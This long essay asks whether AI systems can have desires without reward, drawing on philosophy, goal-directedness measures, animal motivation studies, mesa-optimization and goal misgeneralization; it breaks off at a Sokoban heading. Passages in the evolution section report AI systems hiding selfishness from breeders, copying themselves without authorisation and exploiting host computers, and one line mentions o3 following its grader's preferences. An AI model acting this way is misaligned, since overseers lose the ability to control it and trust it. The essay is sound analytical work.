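A thermostat switches on a boiler whenever the room is colder than its setting, so on the simplest action-based account it desires a warm room. On the version that includes beliefs, it has at most a trivial desire, because it can do only one thing and believe hardly anything. Dennett allows it a handful of beliefs but regards it as a degenerate case. The same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment, so its states are scarcely about heat. They would be more clearly about heat if the device could also recognise shivering people, buy fuel and check the windows for draughts. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many different ways, and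 no single chemical explanation covers them all, so only the animal's desire for food unifies them. A thermostat fails this test because one mechanical explanation already covers every case.

A chess program is a much stronger candidate for having motivation. In Dennett's example, a program declines to take a knight because it "knows" that doing so would eventually lose it a rook. Few people could predict the move by tracing the electronics, but anyone who plays chess can predict it by assuming that the program wants to win. The program also clearly counts as motivated on the action-based account, since it chooses whichever move its search rates as best. On the reward account, the answer depends on the program. The results of AlphaZero's games drove its learning during training, so it desired to win if the scoring of those games counts as part of the system. On the same account, AlphaZero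 stopped desiring to win when its training ended, and a program whose rules a person wrote by hand never desired anything, even though both play to win.

For the third case, suppose that a base model receives a story in which a ship's captain is determined to reach harbour before a storm, and continues the captain's speech. Assuming that the captain wants to reach harbour is an excellent way to predict the text, so there is a desire by Dennett's test, at least for the length of the passage, though whether it belongs to the model or only to the character is a separate question. The action-based account offers less support for attributing a desire to the model. The model will continue a story about a captain who means to sink the ship just as fluently, so it has no lasting disposition to reach harbour. It does have a lasting disposition to produce likely text, but that doesn't show that it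 wants to, just as the lasting disposition to stutter in the first example doesn't show that the woman wants to stutter. Better evidence would be a model that used various means to make its predictions come true, such as choosing words that made the rest of the story easier to predict.

The fourth case is an assistant that nobody has prompted. No computation is running, and the model is only a set of stored numbers. Philosophers distinguish occurrent desires, which are active in the mind at the moment, from standing desires, which can persist while inactive. Ben may want new skates for three months but think of them only now and then, and he still wants them while he sleeps. An unprompted assistant has no occurrent desires, but it could similarly have a standing desire for an outcome if it would push towards that outcome under almost any prompt. The o3 snapshots that followed their grader's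 preferences on many kinds of coding task are a possible example. An assistant that takes up whatever goal it receives has a general readiness to help but no standing desire for any of the outcomes.

| Account | Thermostat | Chess program | Base model writing the captain's speech | Assistant nobody has prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to act on beliefs | Barely | Yes, within the game | No lasting desire to reach harbour | Perhaps a standing desire |
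| Reward-based learning | No | Only while learning from its results | No | No, unless it is still learning from reward |
| Feeling or need | No | No | No | No |
| Success in prediction | Barely | Yes | Yes, within the passage | Nothing to predict until someone prompts it |

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine the harder case of an assistant at work. They regard language models' sensitivity to small changes in wording as potentially the most serious objection to the view that they have desires, because it makes their behaviour hard to explain by any one goal. One response they consider is that every conversation creates a new agent with its own desires. Another is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies the varying behaviour. Coding agents now carry out long plans and revise them when they fail, and desires explain this kind of behaviour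 well. But users set those agents' objectives, and most agents start each session without memories of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether such systems have desires.

### Does the reward account make the argument true by definition?

On the feeling account, the answer is "no" in all four cases, for reasons unrelated to reward. The account excludes AlphaZero as firmly as a base model, so it doesn't support the claim that reward is the only source of motivation. The reward account comes much closer to supporting it. If desiring consists of using representations to drive reward-based learning, then a system that has never learned from reward has no desires, and premise 1 is nearly true by definition.

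On Schroeder's account, whether a system has desires depends on whether its own representations drive its learning, not on whether it has a history of external reward. A curious learner that rewarded itself for surprising discoveries could have desires without any external reward signal. A chatbot that developers trained on millions of scores and then froze would have none, because its representations no longer drive any learning.

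The larger difficulty is that we can't predict what a system will do from a definition of desire. On Schroeder's account, desires need not have their familiar effects on action, feeling and thought. As critics have pointed out, a creature could then desire sunny days without enjoying them or being at all inclined to bring them about. Conversely, a hand-written chess program has no desires in this sense but still plays to checkmate its opponent. So the reward account might establish step 3, that the system has no motivation, but only by giving up the connection with behaviour that step 4 requires.

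Schroeder replies that desire is a natural kind, something whose underlying nature science has to discover, as chemistry discovered what water is. He argues that in humans a single structure, the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system, is the common cause of the actions, the pleasures and some of the thoughts that people associate with wanting. If he is right, learning that an animal lacks this system is good evidence that it will lack those effects too. This inference is much weaker for machines, because engineers can produce the effects by other means, as they did in chess long before AlphaZero.

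A more modest prediction, which may be correct, is that a system without reward-based learning should be bad at acquiring new aims from experience or giving up a habit that no longer gets results. This resembles the claim that remained after the comparison of update rules, that goals come from feedback on one's own actions. Researchers could test the prediction by changing which actions succeed and seeing whether the system adjusts. There may be ways to adjust without reward-based learning, since language models with frozen parameters adapt to examples and corrections within a conversation. A system that never adjusted might still have aims that it couldn't change.

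### Representing a goal and having one

Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing in the program stated that aim. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways this could happen.

The chess program might form the goal of deploying its queen during play and then look for moves that achieve it, in which case it represents the goal. Or it might contain an instruction to move the queen whenever the game is at an early stage. It then follows a rule that it does not represent, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. In a third version, the program is trying to control the centre of the board, but good opponents regularly exploit its poor tactics until only the queen can protect its knights.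 In this version, as Cummins observes, only the opponent is aiming for the early queen move.

All three programs behave as if they wanted the queen out early, but they would behave differently if circumstances changed. The third would not bring its queen out early against a weak opponent. The first could give up the goal if it worked out that the move was a mistake, whereas the second has no goal to reconsider. Cummins says that information counts as a belief only if the system can use it as a premise in reasoning and check it against evidence. Similarly, it seems reasonable to count something as a goal only if the system can plan towards it by various means.

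A system that represents a goal has that goal only if it also uses the representation to select its own actions. A chess player represents the opponent's plan in order to defeat it, and the base model could represent the captain's wish to reach harbour merely to predict his next sentence. Dennett would require less, since he thinks that having a goal is just being reliably predictable in terms of it. On either view, whether a system has a goal or only represents it does not depend on whether a reward produced the goal.

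### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a quantitative measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given outcome than by assuming that it acts at random.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves one way or the other. Getting the cheese has a utility (a number for how good an outcome is) of +1, and missing it has −1. The next step is to describe how a mouse that pursues cheese would behave. Since such a mouse might be clumsy, there is a prediction for every level of competence, and each assumes as little as possible beyond that level:

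predicted probability of an action ∝ e^(β × expected utility of the action)

At β = 0 the predicted mouse moves at random, and as β grows it heads for the cheese more and more reliably. The score uses whichever β best fits the real mouse:

score = average log-probability of the real actions under the best β − average log-probability under random choice

For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best fit is β = log 2, or about 0.69. The average log-probability of its moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random choice, so its score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's location.

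The lectern, which can do only one thing, scores 0. A thermostat that always switches the right way scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. Very simple devices can therefore score well, although a system that makes many varied choices can score much higher. The score also does not depend on how a system learned. The utility is the observer's hypothesis about the behaviour and need not be a reward that the system ever received, so a rewarded network and an imitator that act alike get the same score.

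MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero towards an outcome it cannot influence. This theorem helps with the dispute between Sutton and Patel over whether prediction is a goal. A model that predicts a fixed text cannot influence whether the next word is "mat", so it must score zero towards that outcome, and Sutton's doubt applies there. The model does influence whether its own guess is correct and may score very highly towards that outcome, which fits Patel's claim that prediction is a goal.

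The team also tried the measure on a simulated agent that crosses a small grid towards a target while avoiding a cliff. As the agent's moves became more random, its score fell, as expected. When the team enlarged the target from one square to four, the agent's score for the official reward also fell, because success was now easier and so weaker evidence of trying. But the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so its behaviour still fit a narrower goal very well. So the goal that best explains an agent's behaviour can differ from the one its designers rewarded, even when the agent does its task perfectly.

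The measure's results depend heavily on which outcomes researchers test, so a low score may only mean that nobody tested the right one. Given a flexible enough utility function, any system whose behaviour is fully predictable gets the maximum score when the outcome tested is its own actions. Measuring how strongly a language model pursues the text it writes would therefore be uninformative. Because the measure describes behaviour in one set of conditions, it can't distinguish a real goal from another that coincides with it in those conditions.

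Performance also depends on ability, and a clumsy mouse might be trying as hard as a skilful one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate the two by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

The researchers had eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic stack virtual blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks whose heights it did not know. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement was off by about 10%. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model could estimate a height as a standalone task, and used the result to calculate how tall its towers should be. If random towers average 15 cm, the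 model's measuring ability would allow 17 cm, and its real towers average 16.5 cm, then its goal-directedness is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. Other tasks required the model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, the program also changed a fifth of the model's actions at random and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

Most of the models scored below 1. Every one of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little but did not close the gap, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the team measured a fairly stable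 property of each model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities.

These models are now long out of date, and the method assumes that a model makes a full effort on the small tests of ability. Everitt and colleagues also measured only how far a model pursued the goal in its prompt. A model that stopped measuring early may have been following another tendency from its training, such as keeping answers short. All eight models were commercial assistants, so we cannot tell from the results whether a model trained without reward would do better or worse. The results still show that effort towards a goal comes in degrees and that training for assistants, which usually includes reward, does not guarantee much effort.

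*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a language model's moves towards a goal on a grid with the best possible moves. The researchers also trained probes, small programs that try to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, even when they were not the best available. After the model had reasoned in writing, its internal activity contained less information about the map and more about the next move. Such probes might one day find a goal that nobody had put in the prompt, although researchers would first have to guess what to look for.

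## What human motivation does and does not show

People who doubt that an AI system could want anything often argue by comparison with humans. They say a person's motives come partly from rewards and punishments and partly from drives that evolution built, such as hunger and fear. They conclude that a network that has only learned to predict text has no motives, because it has neither source.

The inference assumes that motives come only from reward or evolved drives. Experiments on animals and people can partly test this assumption by checking whether subjects ever pursue something that no reward taught them to pursue. They can't test it fully, because all the subjects have evolved drives.

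Psychologists once gave reward an even larger role. When the psychologist Edward Deci began his experiments around 1970, most of his colleagues were behaviourists. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes their dominant view: external consequences control behaviour by making particular actions more or less probable. This is close to premise 1, applied to animals. Few people now defend the behaviourist view in that form, so the inference from humans rests mostly on evolution.

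### The case from natural selection

Zador and LeCun argue in Scientific American that people associate intelligence with a wish to dominate because the two occurred together in primate history. Intelligence gave our ancestors a means of rising within the group, but it does not generate the drive for dominance "any more than horns do". They cite female Asian elephants, which live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and orangutans, which live mostly alone. In both species, males do most of the fighting, over access to females, so dominance seems to be linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. But elephants still have many other drives, so the comparison shows only that an intelligent animal can lack this particular one.

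Drexler's version of the argument, in *The Resource Frame*, is that natural selection produces survival drives and training should not. Natural selection acts on whole organisms. Those that failed to keep themselves alive left no descendants, so every mental capacity in today's animals developed to serve survival and reproduction. Training selects parameters only for task performance, so developers can copy a model, switch it off for a month or replace it without affecting which ones are favoured.

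Many things an organism must do are therefore optional for an AI system, including reproducing, repairing itself and acting to stay in existence. Even long-term learning does not require an individual that lasts. Drexler gives the example of a fleet of machines that pool their experience and all receive the same updates, so knowledge persists even if individual machines do not. He also notes that using reinforcement learning to train a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all.

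The strongest form of the argument is that a survival drive is a complicated mechanism, so its presence needs an explanation. Animals have one because creatures without it died out over billions of years. Nothing comparable happens to neural networks in training, so on this argument there is no reason to expect them to have one.

This is a good reason not to assume that every intelligent system has an instinct for self-preservation, but a system without that instinct might still protect itself as a means to some other goal, as Russell's coffee-fetching machine would. The point also has little bearing on motives unrelated to survival, which are enough to refute the claim that a system without reward or evolved drives wants nothing.

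### Domesticated and feral systems

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, drew the opposite conclusion from evolution. He argued in 2023 that AI systems will undergo natural selection, which will make them selfish. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some kinds leave more descendants than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems arguably meet all three, since they differ and developers copy features of the more successful ones into later systems.

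Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that a dog kennel also meets Hendrycks's three conditions. Many breeds are nevertheless meek and obedient, because breeders have long killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. Hendrycks's conclusion requires *blind* selection, but his conditions establish only selection of some kind. So far, people have controlled which AI systems get built and released. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models in the wild. Engineers also make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from rival systems, while standard natural selection works mostly through small variations passed from parent to offspring.

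Boudry and Friederich call such systems domesticated, meaning that people control their reproduction. The term does not imply that the systems are safe, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for lethality. They say that systems would "go feral" if they began to copy themselves without supervision, and they agree with Hendrycks that truly Darwinian competition among superintelligent systems would be very dangerous.

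An AI system might also work out what its breeders were selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already have to be selfish to do this, so the scenario cannot explain how it became selfish. This seems right as an answer to Hendrycks, but it would not answer someone who thought ordinary training could give a system aims of its own before any such selection took place.

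The debate resumed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, when Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment selects. Boudry objected in a commentary that they overstated how close AI is to the ecosystem scenario.

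Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can go wrong too. Breeders can judge very complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Deception would give a system leverage over people, which could help it gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Müller and colleagues add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have exploited weaknesses in host computers to make unauthorised copies. They accept that this copying did not result from evolution, but think it makes the ecosystem scenario possible.

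Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged by outward traits for thousands of years, knowing nothing of genetics. That is true, but breeders did not risk a failure too rare to appear during breeding and too large to correct afterwards. He also denies that language models deceive in the biological sense. Deception affects the future spread of an animal's genes, whereas a deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

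This second reply proves less than it seems to. A neutered dog that waits for its owner to leave the room before stealing a sausage does nothing to spread its genes. Boudry would presumably say that the dog inherited its cunning from ancestors whose genes did benefit from it. But in that case a past process of selection is enough, and every trained model has been through one. The real difference is that evolution favoured survival and reproduction in the dog's ancestors, while training favoured accurate predictions or high scores in the model.

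Both sides are arguing about selfishness, and neither position implies indifference. The domestication analogy counts against the view that an AI system would want nothing. Breeders selected border collies for herding over generations, and a pet collie that has never seen a sheep may try to herd children. Breeding for usefulness gave it a strong motive that serves its breeders and does little for its own survival. If training resembles breeding, we should expect trained systems to have whatever motives went along with good performance, which may not be the ones their developers intended.

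### Learning and playing without reward

The other half of the inference, that animals learn what to pursue from rewards, has a long experimental record. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a complex maze over 17 days. Simply Psychology's *Latent Learning* gives the schedule:

| Group | Days 1–10 | Days 11–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Always rewarded | Food at the end of the maze | Food at the end of the maze |
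| Never rewarded | No food | No food |
| Rewarded late | No food | Food at the end of the maze |

The always-rewarded rats steadily improved, and the never-rewarded rats improved little. The late group was also slow for ten days, but once its rats found food, they soon matched the always-rewarded rats and then did better (Ormrod, 2008). A group that had only just begun to learn the maze could not have caught up so fast. Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the layout all along but had no reason to show it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

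The experiment is weaker evidence that animals can learn without reward than textbooks often suggest. *Tell me why*, a review of research on memory, notes that getting out of the maze was itself a small reward, so even the "unrewarded" rats may have been rewarded. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* examined 48 introductory textbooks published between 1948 and 2004 and found errors including the claim that latent learning proves beyond doubt that animals can learn without reinforcement. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* discusses an experiment in which some rats explored a maze in advance while others only got used to confinement. The type of unrewarded exposure significantly affected how they later learned to find the reward.

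Even if Tolman was entirely right, his result gives some support to the argument from missing reward. For ten days the rats knew the way through the maze but made little use of that knowledge. By analogy, a language model could know a great deal about the world without being moved to do anything in it. But the analogy also suggests that this might change quickly. The late group needed no further training in the maze once food gave it a reason to hurry, and food did so only because the rats were hungry.

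Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, found a clearer case of unrewarded activity. He and his colleagues put a mechanical puzzle in rhesus monkeys' cages for two weeks and offered no reward for solving it. The monkeys began to play with it immediately. On the thirteenth and fourteenth days, they solved it in under 60 seconds about two-thirds of the time, according to a summary by the consultancy Zviran. Harlow's team proposed that monkeys have a "manipulation drive", meaning that they find the task itself rewarding. If so, something other than food, pain or praise can motivate an animal, and premise 1 is false on the motivator reading. The monkeys may still have needed a drive that evolution gave them.

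Deci studied the same kind of interest in people. His students worked on Soma, a puzzle of seven pieces that fit together into a cube and many other shapes. According to the University of Rochester's account of the experiment, he offered some of the students money for each shape they assembled. He then announced that the puzzle period was over and left them alone for about ten minutes with the puzzle and some magazines. He measured their own interest in the puzzle by how long they kept working on it without being asked or paid.

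*Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (Deci, 1971) reports two laboratory experiments with 24 students each and a field experiment with 8. Students who were paid tended to lose interest in the activity once the payments stopped, while students who were praised tended to become more interested. These samples were tiny, but *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. It measured how rewards changed the time people freely spent on an activity afterwards. Rewards for taking part lowered it by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36 and rewards for doing well by 0.28.

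Psychologists have disputed the finding that payment weakens people's interest in a task ever since it appeared. A 1994 meta-analysis by Cameron and Pierce found that the effect was minimal and mostly unimportant for schools. Deci, Koestner and Ryan argue in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001) that this analysis was seriously flawed. The dispute hardly matters for the argument from missing reward, because both sides accept that the interest exists without payment.

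Deci's students are also less useful than Harlow's monkeys because they had probably often been praised for solving puzzles before university. A behaviourist could therefore say that past rewards explained their interest. To rule this out, an experiment would have to motivate an animal to pursue something that had never brought it anything good.

### Wanting what had only ever been unpleasant

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, did this with salt. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall, with its own sound, the rat received a squirt of solution about three times as salty as seawater. The rats gaped in disgust. They soon learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever signalled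 sugar water, which they liked, and a third signalled nothing.

After at least 50 of these pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the effects of a severe salt shortage. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so they had never experienced one. The next day, the researchers presented the salt lever without salt. The rats approached it the first time it appeared and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the injections had not simply made them more active.

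The rats did not taste the salt solution again until later that day. They then showed signs of pleasure, such as licking movements, about 40 times as often as before. But they could not have learned to approach the lever from that taste, because they had already approached it. Once their salt levels had returned to normal, the lever no longer attracted them.

Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a model from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. If we leave out any rewards expected later, the model reduces to this:

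present pull of a cue = learned value + log κ

Here κ (kappa) represents the current state of the brain's motivational circuits. When that state is the same as during training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the cue's pull equals its learned value. Suppose, for illustration, that the salt lever has a learned value of −2. If a salt shortage raises κ to 55, log κ is about 4 and the pull becomes about +2. The rat now wants the lever it used to avoid, although the lever's learned value has not changed. If only learned values mattered, the rat would have kept avoiding the lever until it had tasted the salt and found it pleasant.

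Recordings from dopamine neurons, which are central to reward learning, fit this explanation. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that a taste of salt pushed these neurons' activity below its normal level in rats that had enough sodium. In rats that lacked sodium, the same taste produced peaks in activity even larger than those for sugar. Salt could therefore act as a punishment or a reward, depending on the state of the body.

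This complicates the comparison between animals and trained networks. A reinforcement learner receives its score from outside, from the developer's program, whereas a rat's own brain determines whether salt is good or bad. In AI terms, even an ordinary food reward is closer to an intrinsic reward, one that the learner computes for itself.

Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the rats' earlier experience with the sugar lever may have made them more readily attracted to another lever. They also contrast their result with previous studies, in which rats newly short of salt didn't act to get it until they had tasted it while in that condition. The rats in this experiment were drawn to the lever, but they may not have been able to plan how to get salt. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a sudden craving than of a goal that a rat would pursue by any available means.

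Even so, the salt experiment refutes the claim that an animal can be motivated to pursue something only if that thing has rewarded it, because the rats were suddenly attracted to salt after having only bad experiences of it. The experiment does not refute the claim that a motive requires inborn motivational machinery, since the attraction depended on an appetite for salt that every rat inherits. The behaviour of Tolman's rats, Harlow's monkeys and Deci's students cannot refute that claim either, because the rats were hungry, the monkeys belonged to a curious species, and the students had human brains.

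Evidence from animals can't confirm that motivation requires inborn machinery, because every animal has that machinery. Only artificial systems could let us observe something without it. No individual rat learned its appetite for salt from reward. Natural selection produced the appetite by changing the genes that rats inherit, which shows that a selection process can build a motive into a creature before it has any experience. This doesn't show whether gradient descent can build something similar into a network.

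### Foundational drives and learned patterns

Drexler recognises that a language model trained on human behaviour may act to preserve itself, but he distinguishes such *learned patterns* from *foundational drives*, which organise everything else about a creature, as survival and reproduction do in animals. Learned patterns appear in contexts that prompt them, and developers can change them, so he thinks the risks they pose depend on how people train and use AI and are easier to reduce.

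This distinction combines two different questions, where a motive came from and how much it depends on circumstances. The salt experiment shows that a drive can be as foundational as any other and still depend almost completely on context. The appetite for salt is inherited and keeps the animal alive, yet a laboratory rat may never show it, and a researcher who tested only healthy rats would conclude that they hate strong salt. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* treats this dependence as normal. Food is more rewarding when an animal is hungry, and warmth is more rewarding when it is cold. A cue that predicts food produces intense motivation in a hungry animal but much less in a full one.

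Learned patterns can be very stable. People learn their accents, and many keep them for life. So the number of situations in which a model protects itself does not show whether this behaviour is superficial or whether it is only imitation. Drexler may still be right that developers can change learned patterns more easily, but that is a prediction about the effects of further training, and they would have to test it for each pattern.

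A more useful part of the distinction is that an animal's drives work together. Hunger, thirst, fear and the appetite for salt all help keep the same body alive. Patterns that a model has learned from many different writers need not work together in this way. The model might defend its existence when playing a threatened robot and calmly accept deletion when playing a monk. A desire that appeared under almost any prompt would be closer to a drive, wherever it came from.

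### Intellect without initiative

The strongest human evidence for indifference comes from neurology. In the early 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane began to describe patients who did almost nothing unless somebody prompted them. He and Bruno Dubois reviewed the condition in 2001 in *Auto-Activation Deficit*. The condition typically follows damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain, for example from carbon monoxide poisoning. The basal ganglia are clusters of cells deep in the brain that help turn motives into action.

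Left alone, these patients may sit or lie still for hours without seeming bored or unhappy. Some report that their minds were empty the whole time. But they are not paralysed, and their intellect is largely intact. When somebody asks them a question or gives them a task, they can often respond well, but afterwards they become inactive again.

*Disconnecting Force from Money* (2008), by Liane Schmidt and colleagues, investigated auto-activation deficit by asking 13 patients with the condition to squeeze a handgrip. When told how hard to squeeze, they adjusted their force as well as 13 people with Parkinson's disease did. In another task, a harder squeeze earned more of the money on offer. The Parkinson's patients squeezed harder for larger sums, but the patients with auto-activation deficit did not, although their skin responses to the sums were similar to the Parkinson's group's. They apparently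 registered that more money was at stake but did not act on it.

These patients show that an intelligent mind can have little initiative, which is evidence against the view that sufficient intelligence automatically brings a drive to act. They also resemble the system Kaplan imagines, which sits and waits for input. Their response to money is a real example of the difference between representing the value of an outcome and being moved by it.

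A network could conceivably acquire great knowledge without ever having had a drive, because the training program adjusts its parameters whether or not anything in the network "wants" to learn. This weakens one objection to using the patients as a model for AI, which is that they became intelligent before they lost their initiative. The objection is based on how people learn, since a child with no curiosity and no wish to please anyone would presumably learn very little.

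More seriously, the patients support only the weakest version of the conclusion, that a system lacks initiative. The patients pursue a task once somebody gives them one, so they can still have goals.

Before their injuries, the patients had lived ordinary lives, with food, praise, pain and money, and they still lost their initiative when a particular part of the brain stopped working, so a lack of reward did not cause their condition. Robinson and Berridge's rats had only ever found salt disgusting, but they came to want it when another part of the brain became active. In both cases, motivation depended on how the brain was working at the time, and past reward was a poor guide to it.

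A person can therefore be intelligent without having the drive to act, and it is reasonable to think that a machine might be too. But the patients' condition came from injury to the basal ganglia, not from training, so it does not show whether text prediction leaves out the drive to act or whether reinforcement learning adds it. Researchers can find that out only by studying trained networks to see what each kind of training builds into them.

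## How agents acquire goals nobody specified

It is easiest to watch goals form in trained networks in games and simulations, because researchers know exactly which signal an agent learned from and can build a new level to see what it pursues when circumstances change. An agent trained on external reward scores is not a counterexample to premise 1 on the score reading, but it can show that a system may pursue something other than what its trainers rewarded.

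### Optimizers that training produces

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish the purpose that shaped a system from any goal the system itself pursues. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself does no searching. They call a system an "optimizer" only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it.

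Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through possible parameters. The network it produces usually isn't an optimizer, but it could be. Hubinger and colleagues call gradient descent the base optimizer, and a network that runs a search of its own a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* being their opposite of *meta*). The base objective is what training selects for, such as expected reward. The mesa-objective is what the network's own search optimizes for, and nobody specifies it. Training retains it because it led to good results in the training environment, though other objectives might have done equally well there.

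Their example resembles Turner's red object. An agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Only a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors would show whether it had learned to seek doors or red things.

Why would training produce a network that searches at all, instead of one that follows ready-made rules? Hubinger and colleagues answer with a toy model:

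optimization applied to each situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total effort that training can use, and N is the number of situations that each need a different policy. The network's own search adds x effort in each situation, and building a network capable of that search takes f(x) of the training effort. Training must divide the remaining effort among all N situations, whereas the network's search goes entirely into the situation at hand.

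Suppose that P is 1,000 and that building a network able to contribute 10 units by searching uses 400, leaving 600 to divide among the situations. With 10 situations, ready-made rules supply 100 units to each, while the searching network gets 60 + 10 = 70. With 100 situations, rules supply 10 units to each and the searching network gets 6 + 10 = 16. Search does better when there are more than 40 situations. The model makes several doubtful assumptions, as its creators admit, including that every situation needs a completely different policy, but it does explain why varied tasks might favour networks that plan.

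The formula doesn't require the training signal to be a reward. Hubinger and colleagues mostly discuss reinforcement learning, but they expect that mesa-optimizers could also appear in other kinds of training. They suggest that a network that has to predict people, who pursue goals, might reuse the mechanisms it uses for prediction to pursue goals itself. This was speculation in 2019, and they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time.

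### Running past the coin

Two years later, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues a goal its trainers did not intend when it meets new conditions. The best-known agent in the paper played CoinRun, a simple video game in which it started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned a reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

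The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to go right instead of to get the coin.

The success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent is pursuing the coin, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. That small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues' own agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so it may have been weakly attracted to coins.

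Small changes to the training levels had large effects on what the agent pursued. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another replication, in which scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to produce an agent that pursued coins anywhere. The reward function was the same in all these cases, so the reward alone did not determine the goal.

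Sometimes the training data don't determine which goal a network learns. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. A third agent was rewarded for opening chests, which required keys, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. The extra keys were useless there, so the agent was pursuing keys for their own sake, although they had originally been a means to reward.

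In one test, researchers found two different targets within the CoinRun agent. Its training used an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic rated the position beside the end wall most highly, with or without a coin. But when the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor kept going right and passed through it all 114 times it got there.

"Go right" is barely a goal, and might be closer to the chess program's fixed rule of moving its queen early. Langosco and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether a system's path is better explained by pursuit of a goal or by a fixed pattern of behaviour. They tried it on paths through a small grid. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a system was pursuing a goal when its path led competently to the place where the target used to be, and 0.07 when the system had memorised one route and got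 stuck after starting elsewhere. They did not apply the test to the CoinRun agent, and they say their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

The agent reached the end of levels it had never seen, getting past obstacles in new places, so it had a goal in the behavioural sense. The level designers had, in effect, accidentally given it this goal by always putting the coin in the same place.

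### Plans inside a Sokoban player

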